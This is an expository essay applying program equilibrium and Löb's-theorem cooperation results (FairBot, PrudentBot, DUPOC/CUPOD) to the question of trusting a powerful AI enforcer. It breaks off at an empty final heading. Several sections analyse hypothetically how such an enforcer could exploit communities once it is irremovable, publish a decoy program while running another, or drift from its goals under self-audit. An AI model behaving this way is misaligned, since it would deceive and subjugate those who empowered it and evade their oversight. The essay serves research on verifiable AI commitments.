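# Inspectable Decision Procedures and Program Equilibrium as a Basis for Trusting an AI Enforcer

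## Why a powerful enforcer's promises are hard to believe

An AI enforcer is an AI system with enough power to make communities keep rules they have agreed on. A community here is a group that lives by its own rules and decides whether to accept the enforcer. Communities may differ over religion, politics or what makes a good life and still want a few shared rules, such as a ban on certain weapons or a guarantee that none of them will seize another's land. But a system strong enough to enforce these rules could also break them. A community therefore needs reason to believe the enforcer will do its job and not exploit the people who accepted it.

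Inspection might give people a reason to trust an AI enforcer's promises. A decision procedure is whatever in a system determines how it acts in a given situation, whether that is handwritten code or the trained weights of a neural network. Nobody can read a king's decision procedure, but an AI's is stored as data that its operators could in principle show to others. Open-source game theory studies games whose players can read one another's decision procedures. A central idea in the field is program equilibrium, a set of programs, one submitted by each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. In some of these games, players reach bargains that would fail if they couldn't read one another's procedures. Whether an enforcer could earn trust this way depends first on why its promises are hard to believe.

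### An institution that could hold to its rules

Groups that distrust each other have long had reason to want an enforcer. In *Committing to Peace*, the political scientist Barbara Walter argues that the two sides in a civil war often find terms both could accept, but negotiations fail because neither can credibly promise to keep terms that create chances for exploitation once the treaty is signed and the armies start to disband. In her account, a settlement needs a third party willing to enforce or verify the demobilisation.

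Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe a far stronger kind of third party in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to store a detailed specification of their values without loss, and to build institutions of AI systems that competently pursue those values until something external stops them or the values require them to stop. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

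Error correction and copies in many places would protect the institution's stored values from anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have said about a new case, but a stored AI mind could spend a long time learning what the founders meant, and the institution could start a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose. Other AI systems would govern, serve as soldiers and run essential services. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that all this is feasible. They are confident that the institution could store its values and defend itself against outsiders, but less certain about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended, and about keeping those goals from shifting later.

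Their paper suggests, speculatively, that groups that disagree might jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between their values, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. They call this a possible "solution to commitment problems". William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), extends the idea to treaties between countries, but adds that the two countries would need a verifiable agreement that all the military and law-enforcement AI on both sides is aligned with the treaty. He thinks future advances in understanding a system's weights would make this possible, at least in principle. This condition is important because communities that could not trust each other's promises would now have to trust the enforcer's.

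### What makes a commitment credible

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect its maker to carry out. In the classic analysis, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) held that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Giving up the freedom to pay more helps the buyer, but only because he can't take that freedom back and the seller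 can see that it is gone.

Schelling also points out that the seller can undo this scheme by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Such a commitment is only as reliable as the person who holds it. A bond posted by a powerful enforcer would therefore offer little assurance, because the enforcer could bribe or frighten almost anyone who held it.

Promises are also hard to believe when nobody can enforce them. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling explains that it is a privilege because a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. He contrasts this with a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, and both would be better off if the promise were binding, but the kidnapper cannot hold him to it once he is free.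 An enforcer asking for power is in a similar position to the prisoner. It may sincerely want to give an assurance but have no way to make it binding.

### The enforcer game

In a small game that models the problem, the community first accepts or refuses the enforcer. If it accepts, the enforcer either keeps the rules or exploits the community.

| What happens | Enforcer's payoff | Community's payoff |
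|---|---|---|
| The community refuses | 1 | 1 |
| The community accepts, and the enforcer keeps the rules | 3 | 3 |
| The community accepts, and the enforcer exploits it | 5 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. Once the community has accepted, the enforcer gets 3 by keeping the rules and 5 by exploiting, so it exploits. The community can foresee this, so it refuses, because refusing brings it 1 and accepting would bring it 0. Each side ends up with 1 when each could have had 3. The enforcer would therefore gain by giving up its option to exploit, if the community could see that it had done so.

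The game assumes that communities can refuse an enforcer. This is true while they are deciding whether to build one or give it power, but not once an AI is strong enough to impose itself without their consent.

### Courts, reputation and repeated dealing

People and firms usually rely on courts to make their promises credible. Acemoglu explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that those who hold political power cannot bind their future actions this way, because no outside agency is strong enough to make them keep an agreement. Human rulers have always been partly constrained, though, because they need soldiers and officials who may desert. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that many past states fell because essential supporters launched a coup or stood aside while others did. An institution whose army and industry run on aligned AI has no such supporters to lose, and with a large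 enough advantage in power it need not fear the rest of the population either. It could still let people change its course by voting, but only its own goals would make it honor the result.

Legal liability is hard to rely on even before an AI becomes dominant. In *Regulating AGI*, Steve Omohundro expects AGI to make regulation by liability obsolete, because such a system could get around cybersecurity, hide where it came from and act strategically. He proposes contracts backed by mathematical proof instead.

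Reputation and repeated dealing look more promising, and they would give the enforcer some reason to be honest early on. Suppose the game repeats, the enforcer values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, and a community that has been exploited refuses in every later round. An honest enforcer receives 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. An enforcer that exploits at once receives 5 and then 1 in each later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty yields more whenever *d* is above one half, which is a modest requirement for a machine that might last for millions of years.

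The result depends entirely on the community's ability to leave. If the enforcer can keep exploiting the community once it has started, it collects 5 in every round, and 5/(1 − *d*) is larger than 3/(1 − *d*) however patient it is. Similarly, an enforcer that is still growing has reason to protect its reputation with the communities it hopes to recruit, but it has little to lose by disappointing them once it no longer needs them.

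Schelling recommends dividing a large bargain into small pieces. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each may fear that the other will cheat, but if they give in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. Communities could similarly give an enforcer narrow powers first and widen them slowly, which would be a sensible precaution as long as they could take the powers back. At some point, however, one more power would make the enforcer too strong to remove. Its good conduct until then is only weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards, because an enforcer that planned to exploit the communities later would have behaved just as well.

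Communities also can't always wait for an enforcer to build up a long record. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on the parties' shared uncertainty about the future, so the parties have to make these deals before they have had time for serious reflection. Communities in that position would have to judge an enforcer they had barely seen at work.

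### How sure a community has to be

Backward induction gave a definite answer because the community knew the enforcer's payoffs, but a real community would be unsure of them. An AI aligned with the compromise might care about keeping the rules, so that exploitation would be worth less than 3 to it. Or its makers might have built in a constraint that it cannot remove. Either kind of enforcer would keep its word, but one that intended to exploit the community would make the same promises, so the community has to estimate the probability that its enforcer will keep them.

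Call the probability of honest enforcement *p*, and let exploitation cost the community *L*, so that its payoff in that case is −*L*. (The table above has *L* = 0.) Accepting is then worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and refusing is worth 1. The community does better by accepting only if

*p* > (1 + *L*)/(3 + *L*).

| Cost of exploitation, *L* | Probability of honest enforcement must exceed | Chance of exploitation must stay below |
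|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.087 |
| 1000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how bad exploitation by a dominant AI would be relative to an ordinary good outcome, and the payoffs of 1 and 3 are just as arbitrary. But the pattern carries over to other numbers. A community can reasonably gamble on an enforcer it thinks will probably cheat if the worst outcome is mild, but even a 1 per cent chance is too much if the worst outcome is irreversible subjugation.

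At *L* = 1000, raising the value of honest enforcement to the community from 3 to 30 would lower the threshold only from 0.998 to 0.972. The threshold falls more when refusal is much worse for the community. For a community in a ruinous war, refusal might be worth −100, which would lower the threshold to about 0.90 with honest enforcement still worth 3. Such a community could have good reason to accept an enforcer that a peaceful neighbour should refuse.

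### The promise not to exploit and the threat to punish

"Keeping the rules" covers two commitments. The enforcer promises not to exploit the communities, and it threatens to punish any community that breaks the rules. It is tempted to break the promise by taking something, and to leave the threat unfulfilled because punishing takes effort and may repair none of the damage. An enforcer that considered only the current case would let the offence pass, and a community that foresaw this would feel free to offend. Schelling describes such threats as ones the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it. The threatener may still want to commit to them, since a threat that everyone believes seldom has to be carried out.

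Power makes an enforcer's threat to punish rule-breakers easier to believe. A dominant enforcer can punish with little effort, and it expects to face other communities and later breaches, so it has a reason to make an example of the first offender. It could make the threat more credible still by following Schelling's advice to attach penalties to acts that everyone can see, such as carrying a weapon and not only using one, and to leave as little as possible to discretion. None of this supports its promise to leave rule-keepers alone, so a community might be quite confident that the enforcer will punish violations and have no idea whether it will keep that promise.

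An enforcer needs people to believe both its threat to punish disobedience and its promise to spare those who obey. In one of Schelling's games, a player can get the outcome he wants only by combining a threat with a promise, because the other player gains nothing by cooperating if he will be taken advantage of anyway. Similarly, people have no reason to obey an enforcer that plunders the obedient along with the disobedient.

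Better means of commitment can also be used against the communities. The house buyer used his bet to take most of the gains from the sale. An enforcer that could visibly bind itself might commit to demanding tribute, and a community facing a credible take-it-or-leave-it offer would do better to accept any terms that leave it better off than refusing. So the communities have to care about what the enforcer commits to as well as how firm the commitment is.

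### Who has to read whom

Much of open-source game theory deals with players who read each other, but in the enforcer game only the enforcer has to open itself to inspection. The community moves first and the enforcer can see whether it accepted, so only the enforcer's later move is in doubt. Schelling reached the same conclusion about his own promise game, in which both players do better if both hold back but each is tempted to cheat. Both need enforceable promises if they have to move at the same moment, but if they move in turn, it is enough for one of them to be able to bind himself, because the other can then go first.

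An enforcer would sometimes want to inspect how the communities make decisions, too. It might be unable to see whether one of them was building a banned weapon, or the bargain might cover what a community's own AI systems will do in future. MacAskill's treaty is an example of the second case, since each country deploys AI that the other has to worry about. Even then, watching what communities do will often work as well as inspecting how they decide.

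### Three questions about a published program

Suppose the enforcer does publish its decision procedure. A community that wants to rely on it has to settle three things.

The identity question is whether the program the enforcer has shown is the one that controls its actions. An enforcer could publish an unobjectionable program and run a different one, or run the published one alongside a second system that can overrule it. People who build an AI and keep it on their own machines can largely check this for themselves, but a community that only receives a file cannot.

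The behaviour question is whether that program does what the enforcer promised in every situation that matters. Schelling's seller could understand the buyer's bet at a glance, but a community could have a complete copy of a neural network and still not be able to predict what it will do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that alignment good enough for a stable institution is probably achievable with enough time and investment, partly because the AI need not handle every edge case the way its makers would. For instance, an AI that guards a weapons ban would do well enough if it stopped all flagrant violations and rarely interfered with normal life. A small community with unusual customs has more reason to worry, because its whole way of life may be an edge case.

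The persistence question is whether the program will stay in force through updates, replacement by successors and changes in the world. Error correction keeps stored data intact, but an AI that acts in the world must keep learning, and even correct processing of new information could shift its goals or the meaning of the concepts that define them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting systems to an earlier state, having fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and testing repeatedly for loyalty. They judge it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. But the institution would be running these checks on itself, so a community outside it would see only a report that all was well and would have to decide whether to believe it.

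Leaving aside the chance that an enforcer turns out honest by luck, *p* is the product of three probabilities: that the program is the real one, that it behaves as promised if it is real, and that it lasts if both of those hold. A community that put each of these at 0.95 would get a *p* of 0.857, below the 0.913 it needs to accept when *L* is 20. To accept, it would have to be a little over 97 per cent sure of each, or about 99.93 per cent sure when *L* is 1000.

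## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

A crude test, in which a program checks whether another program's text is identical to its own, can support cooperation between players who would otherwise cheat each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits the idea to R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988), and notes that Ariel Rubinstein used it again in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named such arrangements program equilibria and worked out which outcomes players could reach with them.

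These results assume that each program reads the one that will actually choose the other player's action (identity) and that nobody can swap programs afterwards (persistence). Under those assumptions, an enforcer could make its terms believable by publishing its program, but a community might still do badly under those terms.

### The program game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives Player 1's payoff first.

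| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The payoffs are the same as in the enforcer game, but here both players are tempted to cheat, and neither can see the other's move before choosing.

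In the program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text as input and returns an action, or a probability for each action, and the players get the resulting payoffs. Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions to run and a file to read and compare.

If both players submit a program that does whatever the other player does, nothing determines whether they both cooperate or both defect. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Programs can avoid this problem by responding to the other player's program instead of the action it will produce.

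The exact-copy program uses a one-line rule to cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and defect otherwise. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot, after the clique of identical programs it cooperates with.

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Player 1 switched to any other program, the texts would differ and Player 2's CliqueBot would defect. Player 1 would then get 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 3. The same holds for Player 2, so neither player gains by switching alone, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

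CliqueBot never has to predict what the other program will do, so it avoids the circularity of two programs each trying to predict the other. It needs its own source code to compare with the other program's. Tennenholtz's programming language supplies this directly, and in other languages a programmer can use a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code.

CliqueBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its owner never gets 0. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 1 against a program that always defects. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on the same text.

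### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz also showed that programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation in a game played only once, by threatening to punish any player who deviates. His result resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, in which players can sustain many different bargains because they expect to meet again and can punish anyone who breaks them.

A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself however the others act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a player who defects can't get less. For two players, the theorem states that programs can sustain an outcome in equilibrium exactly when the players could bring it about by acting independently, at random if they like, and it gives each of them at least its security level. (With more players, the minimum is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible.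 This is sometimes higher than what the player could guarantee itself.)

The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot. Its text lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and, for each player, how the others can hold that player's payoff as low as possible. When the program runs, it compares every other player's text with its own. If they all match, it plays its part. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player this way. Everyone submits the same text, but each copy can look up which player it is acting for, so a single text could give an enforcer and a community different jobs.

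A player who switches programs therefore gets no more than its minimum, and the agreed outcome already gave it at least that much. With two players, no equilibrium can give either player less than its security level, because that player could instead submit a program that guarantees that level whatever the other program contains.

The theorem allows some lopsided bargains. Player 1 might always cooperate while Player 2 defects half the time, which would give Player 1 an average of 1.5 and Player 2 an average of 4. If Player 1 used any other program, the punishment would leave it with only 1. The theorem also covers only players who switch programs alone, and two communities might gain by abandoning a common program together. Barasz and colleagues mention later work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on cooperation that is safe from such coalitions.

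### Commitment devices

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet extended the idea from programs to commitment devices in general. A device is anything that acts for a player and chooses its action in response to the other player's device. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types and both spouses hire flexible ones, neither spouse gains by switching. Either spouse may also do without a lawyer, so the commitments are voluntary.

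Their devices can reach some outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can't. An earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), gives the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. If both enter, each gets 1. A firm that enters alone gets 10, and a firm that stays out gets 0. Taking turns would give each firm 5 on average, but the game happens only once. If each firm's program flips its own coin, the firms will sometimes both enter or both stay out, and the highest equal payoff they can get is about 2.78 each on average.

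A shared lottery solves this. Each player's device submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum determines who enters. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other's number is random. Two communities that claim the same shrine could settle the dispute this way, and an enforcer could carry out the result.

### Believable terms can still be unfair

In the enforcer game, only the enforcer randomizes, so the players need no shared lottery. Suppose the enforcer publishes a program that, if the community accepts, exploits it with probability *q* and keeps the rules with probability 1 − *q*. On average, the community then gets 3(1 − *q*) from accepting, and the enforcer gets 3 + 2*q*.

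| Published probability of exploitation | Enforcer's average payoff | Community's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3.67 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 1 |

Refusing gives the community a payoff of 1, so accepting the program is better as long as *q* is below two thirds. At two thirds the community is indifferent, so an enforcer that wanted to be sure of acceptance would set *q* just below that. The same limit applied when the community was unsure of the enforcer's honesty, but now the enforcer chooses the probability and publishes it.

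Transparency makes the enforcer's terms credible but not necessarily fair. When the community could not believe anything the enforcer said, each side got a payoff of 1. With the program published, the enforcer can get 4.33 while the community still gets 1, so the enforcer takes the whole gain.

The enforcer can gamble less when exploitation is catastrophic, and more when the community would do very badly by refusing. It could also take its share more gently, by publishing a program that always keeps the rules and collects a tribute that lowers the community's payoff by just under 2. The community would still do slightly better by accepting, and if the enforcer valued the tribute as much as the community did, it would end up with a payoff of nearly 5.

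### Who commits first

The enforcer does so well in this example because it publishes its program first, and the community can only accept or reject it. If the community could commit first, it might announce that it will accept only a program that never exploits the community. The enforcer would then get 3 for publishing that program and 1 for publishing any other, so it would publish the honest program, and the community would also get 3.

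But the community has to make its threat to refuse believable. If the enforcer ignores the announcement and publishes a program that exploits half the time, accepting is worth 1.5 and refusing only 1, so the community will be tempted to give in. It could guard against this with a constitution that forbids its leaders to accept, or a pact with other communities to refuse together. It could also hand the decision to a program of its own that accepts one exact text and refuses everything else. These commitments work only if the enforcer knows about them before it publishes.

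Communities have an advantage if they agree on terms before anyone builds the enforcer, because an AI that does not exist yet cannot commit to anything. But its developer might make commitments on its behalf. Communities with different values would also still have to bargain over the text.

If both sides commit at once, they may commit to incompatible terms. An enforcer committed to *q* = 1/2 and a community committed to accepting only *q* = 0 will get 1 each, although both would have preferred either program to none. The folk theorem doesn't help them choose, since every value of *q* from 0 to 2/3 is an equilibrium outcome. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2007 version that their construction needs "substantial coordination" for players to do better than punishing each other.

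Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when each side sees the advantage of committing first. He considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone's earlier malicious behaviour created its current options, so it will give in to an existing commitment if that is its best remaining option. Either side can therefore profit by committing before the other. In the resulting commitment race, everyone wants to commit as soon as possible, and Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can end in disaster.

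A community could hurt itself this way even if the enforcer isn't malicious. Suppose it commits early to refusing any enforcer that is allowed to search its temples, and later learns that a neighbour is hiding weapons in temples. It would then have to refuse the program it needs.

Greater intelligence may not remove the danger. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a way for artificial superintelligence (ASI) to solve commitment races, but its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The proposal might still stop a small clash between two commitments from escalating.

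### How a harmless difference destroys cooperation

Exact matching also prevents cooperation between programs that differ only trivially. If two communities each write CliqueBot and one adds a comment on the first line, the programs follow the same rule but defect against each other, and each community gets 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria of this kind extremely fragile for this reason. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

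The program in Tennenholtz's proof would be dangerous if a real enforcer used it, because it punishes any difference in text as if it were a betrayal. Suppose several communities and their enforcer all adopt one charter as their common text. If one community translated the charter into its own language without changing its meaning, it would count as a deviator, and the enforcer would hold it to the lowest payoff the enforcer could impose.

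One remedy is for each program to carry a list of other program texts it will cooperate with. But its author must include only programs that will cooperate in return, and adding an entry changes the program's own text, so the others may no longer recognise it. Barasz and colleagues object that someone outside the program still has to decide which programs belong on the list. The economist Nakayama generalised Howard's program into one that recognises similar programs as well as exact copies. Later designs tolerate more differences by looking for proofs about the other program or by simulating it. Oesterheld compares CliqueBot with four of these designs and finds that, in each pairing, both programs defect.

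The fragility of exact matching matters less when people read the enforcer's program themselves. A community that can understand the program has no reason to reject it over an extra comment in the code, and it can accept any program whose terms it likes. Exact matching is more useful when the community wants to bind itself in advance or can't judge a new program on its merits.

An enforcer that serves for centuries will need repairs, and every repair changes its program text. A community that insisted on an exact match would have to either refuse a version that fixes a security hole or examine and approve each new version.

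### Comparing the weights of a trained network

The weights of a trained network are also a file, so anyone who holds two copies can compare them number by number. Communities could use this to check that the enforcer had given all of them the same network, or that their copy matched the one an auditor had tested. They would need other methods to show that this network controls the enforcer.

But a match between two networks reveals much less about their behaviour than a match between two CliqueBots, because anyone who reads CliqueBot can see that it cooperates with exact copies of itself. Two copies of a program that always defects also match, but they defect against each other. Two communities may know that they have identical copies of a network's weights and still have no idea whether the network will keep its promises. Identical networks can also act differently when they receive different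 inputs, as an enforcer and a community's own AI would.

A mismatch is equally hard to interpret. The comparison fails if a single weight changes slightly, even if the network still acts as before in every case that matters. It also fails if a change makes the enforcer betray one community in rare circumstances. The result doesn't show which kind of change occurred, because the comparison checks only the network's file and not its behavior.

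## Programs that act on proofs about each other

A program can tolerate harmless differences in another program's text if it checks what that program will do. Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, which reads the other player's program and searches for a mathematical proof that that program will cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a claim about what a program will do can be stated as a claim about arithmetic.

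FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, because a short proof shows that CooperateBot will cooperate. Each player then gets 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DefectBot defects against everyone. If the axioms are sound, meaning they prove only true statements, no proof shows that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects and each player gets 1.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is harder to predict, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both searches for a proof to fail.

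### Löb's theorem

In logical notation, □*P* is the statement that *P* has a proof, and ⊢ *P* means that the system does prove *P*. Löb's theorem is then

if ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then ⊢ *P*.

Löb showed that a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" only when it can also prove *P*. This is surprising, because a sound system might seem able to prove the quoted sentence for every *P*.

His argument uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if Ψ has a proof, then *P*". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one, and combining this with Ψ gives a proof of *P*. By the theorem's assumption, *P* is then true. Therefore, if Ψ has a proof, then *P*. This statement is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has proved Ψ, and *P* follows.

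To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let *A* be the statement that Player 1's program cooperates and *B* the statement that Player 2's program cooperates.

1. *A* ↔ □*B*. Player 1's program cooperates exactly when there is a proof that Player 2's does.
2. *B* ↔ □*A*. Player 2's program follows the same rule.
3. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → □*A* ∧ □*B*. A proof that both cooperate yields a proof that each of them does.
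4. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → *A* ∧ *B*. If there are proofs of *A* and of *B*, lines 1 and 2 make both programs cooperate.
5. *A* ∧ *B*. Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "both cooperate" as *P*.

The system can establish lines 1 and 2 by examining the two programs, and the remaining lines follow logically. A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, and both programs cooperate because of it. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that fits the rules when each program responds to a proof, whereas mutual defection would fit just as well if each simply copied the other's action.

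The derivation still works when the two programs' texts differ. Barasz and colleagues proved that FairBot and its relatives respond only to how the other program provably behaves, so adding a comment to that program's code or translating it faithfully makes no difference. A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, and a player who switches to another program therefore gets at most 3.

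The proof has to show how the other program will treat the one relying on it, though. JustBot, a variant in the same paper, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Someone can exploit JustBot with a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everyone else. A community would make the same mistake if it accepted an enforcer because of a proof about how the enforcer treats a neighbouring community.

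### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot even though it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in that case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and will defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with every program.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
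|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives the payoff of the program on the left first.

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for its second test. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it has to prove that FairBot's search fails. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in Peano Arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

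Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot by pointing out that many things in the world "cooperate" blindly, such as a cold virus that doesn't mutate into something worse, and nobody feels bound to cooperate in return. But a community that obeys its enforcer whatever happens is also an unconditional cooperator, and an enforcer that followed PrudentBot's rule would exploit it. Communities therefore have good reason to prefer an enforcer that behaves like FairBot, although PrudentBot gets at least as high a payoff against every program in the table.

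### Searches with a limit

FairBot as described cannot run on a real computer, because it has to determine whether a proof of any length exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports that some readers worried for this reason that some of the results would not carry over to finite computations. Critch (2016) answered this concern with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

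Let □ₖ*P* mean that *P* has a proof of at most *k* characters. Suppose a system can prove that □ₖ*P* implies *P* for every large *k*. Then, once *k* is large enough, *P* has a proof of at most *k* characters. The proof eventually fits within the limit because *k* appears in it only as a written number, so the proof's length grows far more slowly than *k* itself.

The two programs can have different limits and designs. Critch showed that they will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each program's limit is high enough and allows for the length of the other's code. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), names verification software and theorem provers as systems to which the result applies.

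*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two such programs. DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on proof length. It searches every proof of up to *k* characters and cooperates if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

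CUPOD's behavior depends heavily on the proof-length limit *k*. With *k* = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. With *k* at a billion, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

### Why CUPOD defects against itself

CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC. It never exploits another program, because it defects only after proving that the other program will defect, and a sound system proves only what is true. DUPOC never exploits a program that also demands proof of cooperation, but its main virtue is that no program can exploit it, since it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate.

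For large *k*, two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect. The DUPOC result follows from Löb's theorem, as it did for FairBot. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two copies of DUPOC would do, around 95 per cent guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect. In *osgt is weird*, Critch calls the finite proof of cooperation "super-weird".

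Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, though the same intuition makes people expect them to cooperate. To defect, a copy must prove that its twin defects, and the twin defects only if it has found the same proof. This looks like an endless regress, in which case the search should fail and both copies should cooperate. But a proof that they defect would make them defect, and Löb's theorem implies that this self-fulfilling statement is provable. Both copies therefore find the proof and defect.

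A policy of trusting the other side until there is proof that it will defect can therefore lead both sides to defect once each can see how the other works. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between human institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other. They advise institutions to switch from policies like CUPOD's to policies like DUPOC's before revealing their inner workings.

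They also sketch how institutions might cooperate through proof. Inspectors from each side examine the other's policies, culture and staff, and confirm that it will cooperate once it knows the other will. Both sides then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. Each side's policy makes the prediction come true, even though the statement is not a contract and adds no penalties. A version of Löb's theorem whose proof directly matched this reasoning would strengthen the analogy, but in 2022 they had only conjectured that one exists.

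### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look the same with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, but that isn't enough to prove that they choose opposite actions, because the proof checker inside each program may not treat the two actions symmetrically. If it codes one action as 0 and the other as 1, for instance, swapping them could make a proof longer.

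Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the question by building a symmetric proof system. They added names for the two actions to Peano Arithmetic, with an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, but no axiom fixing which is which. Swapping the names turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.

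Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, and vice versa, so the two programs must choose opposite actions when they play each other. No opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while it cooperates, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the value of *k*. This result holds for this proof system, but an asymmetric one might give a different result.

| | DUPOC | CUPOD | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
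|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| CUPOD | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs when *k* is large. CUPOD never does better than DUPOC against any of the four. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, including these four, in which programs that earned more became more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and in every one DUPOC survived and CUPOD died out. The results of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. When they assumed the opposite answer to that problem, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation.

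### What Lean checked

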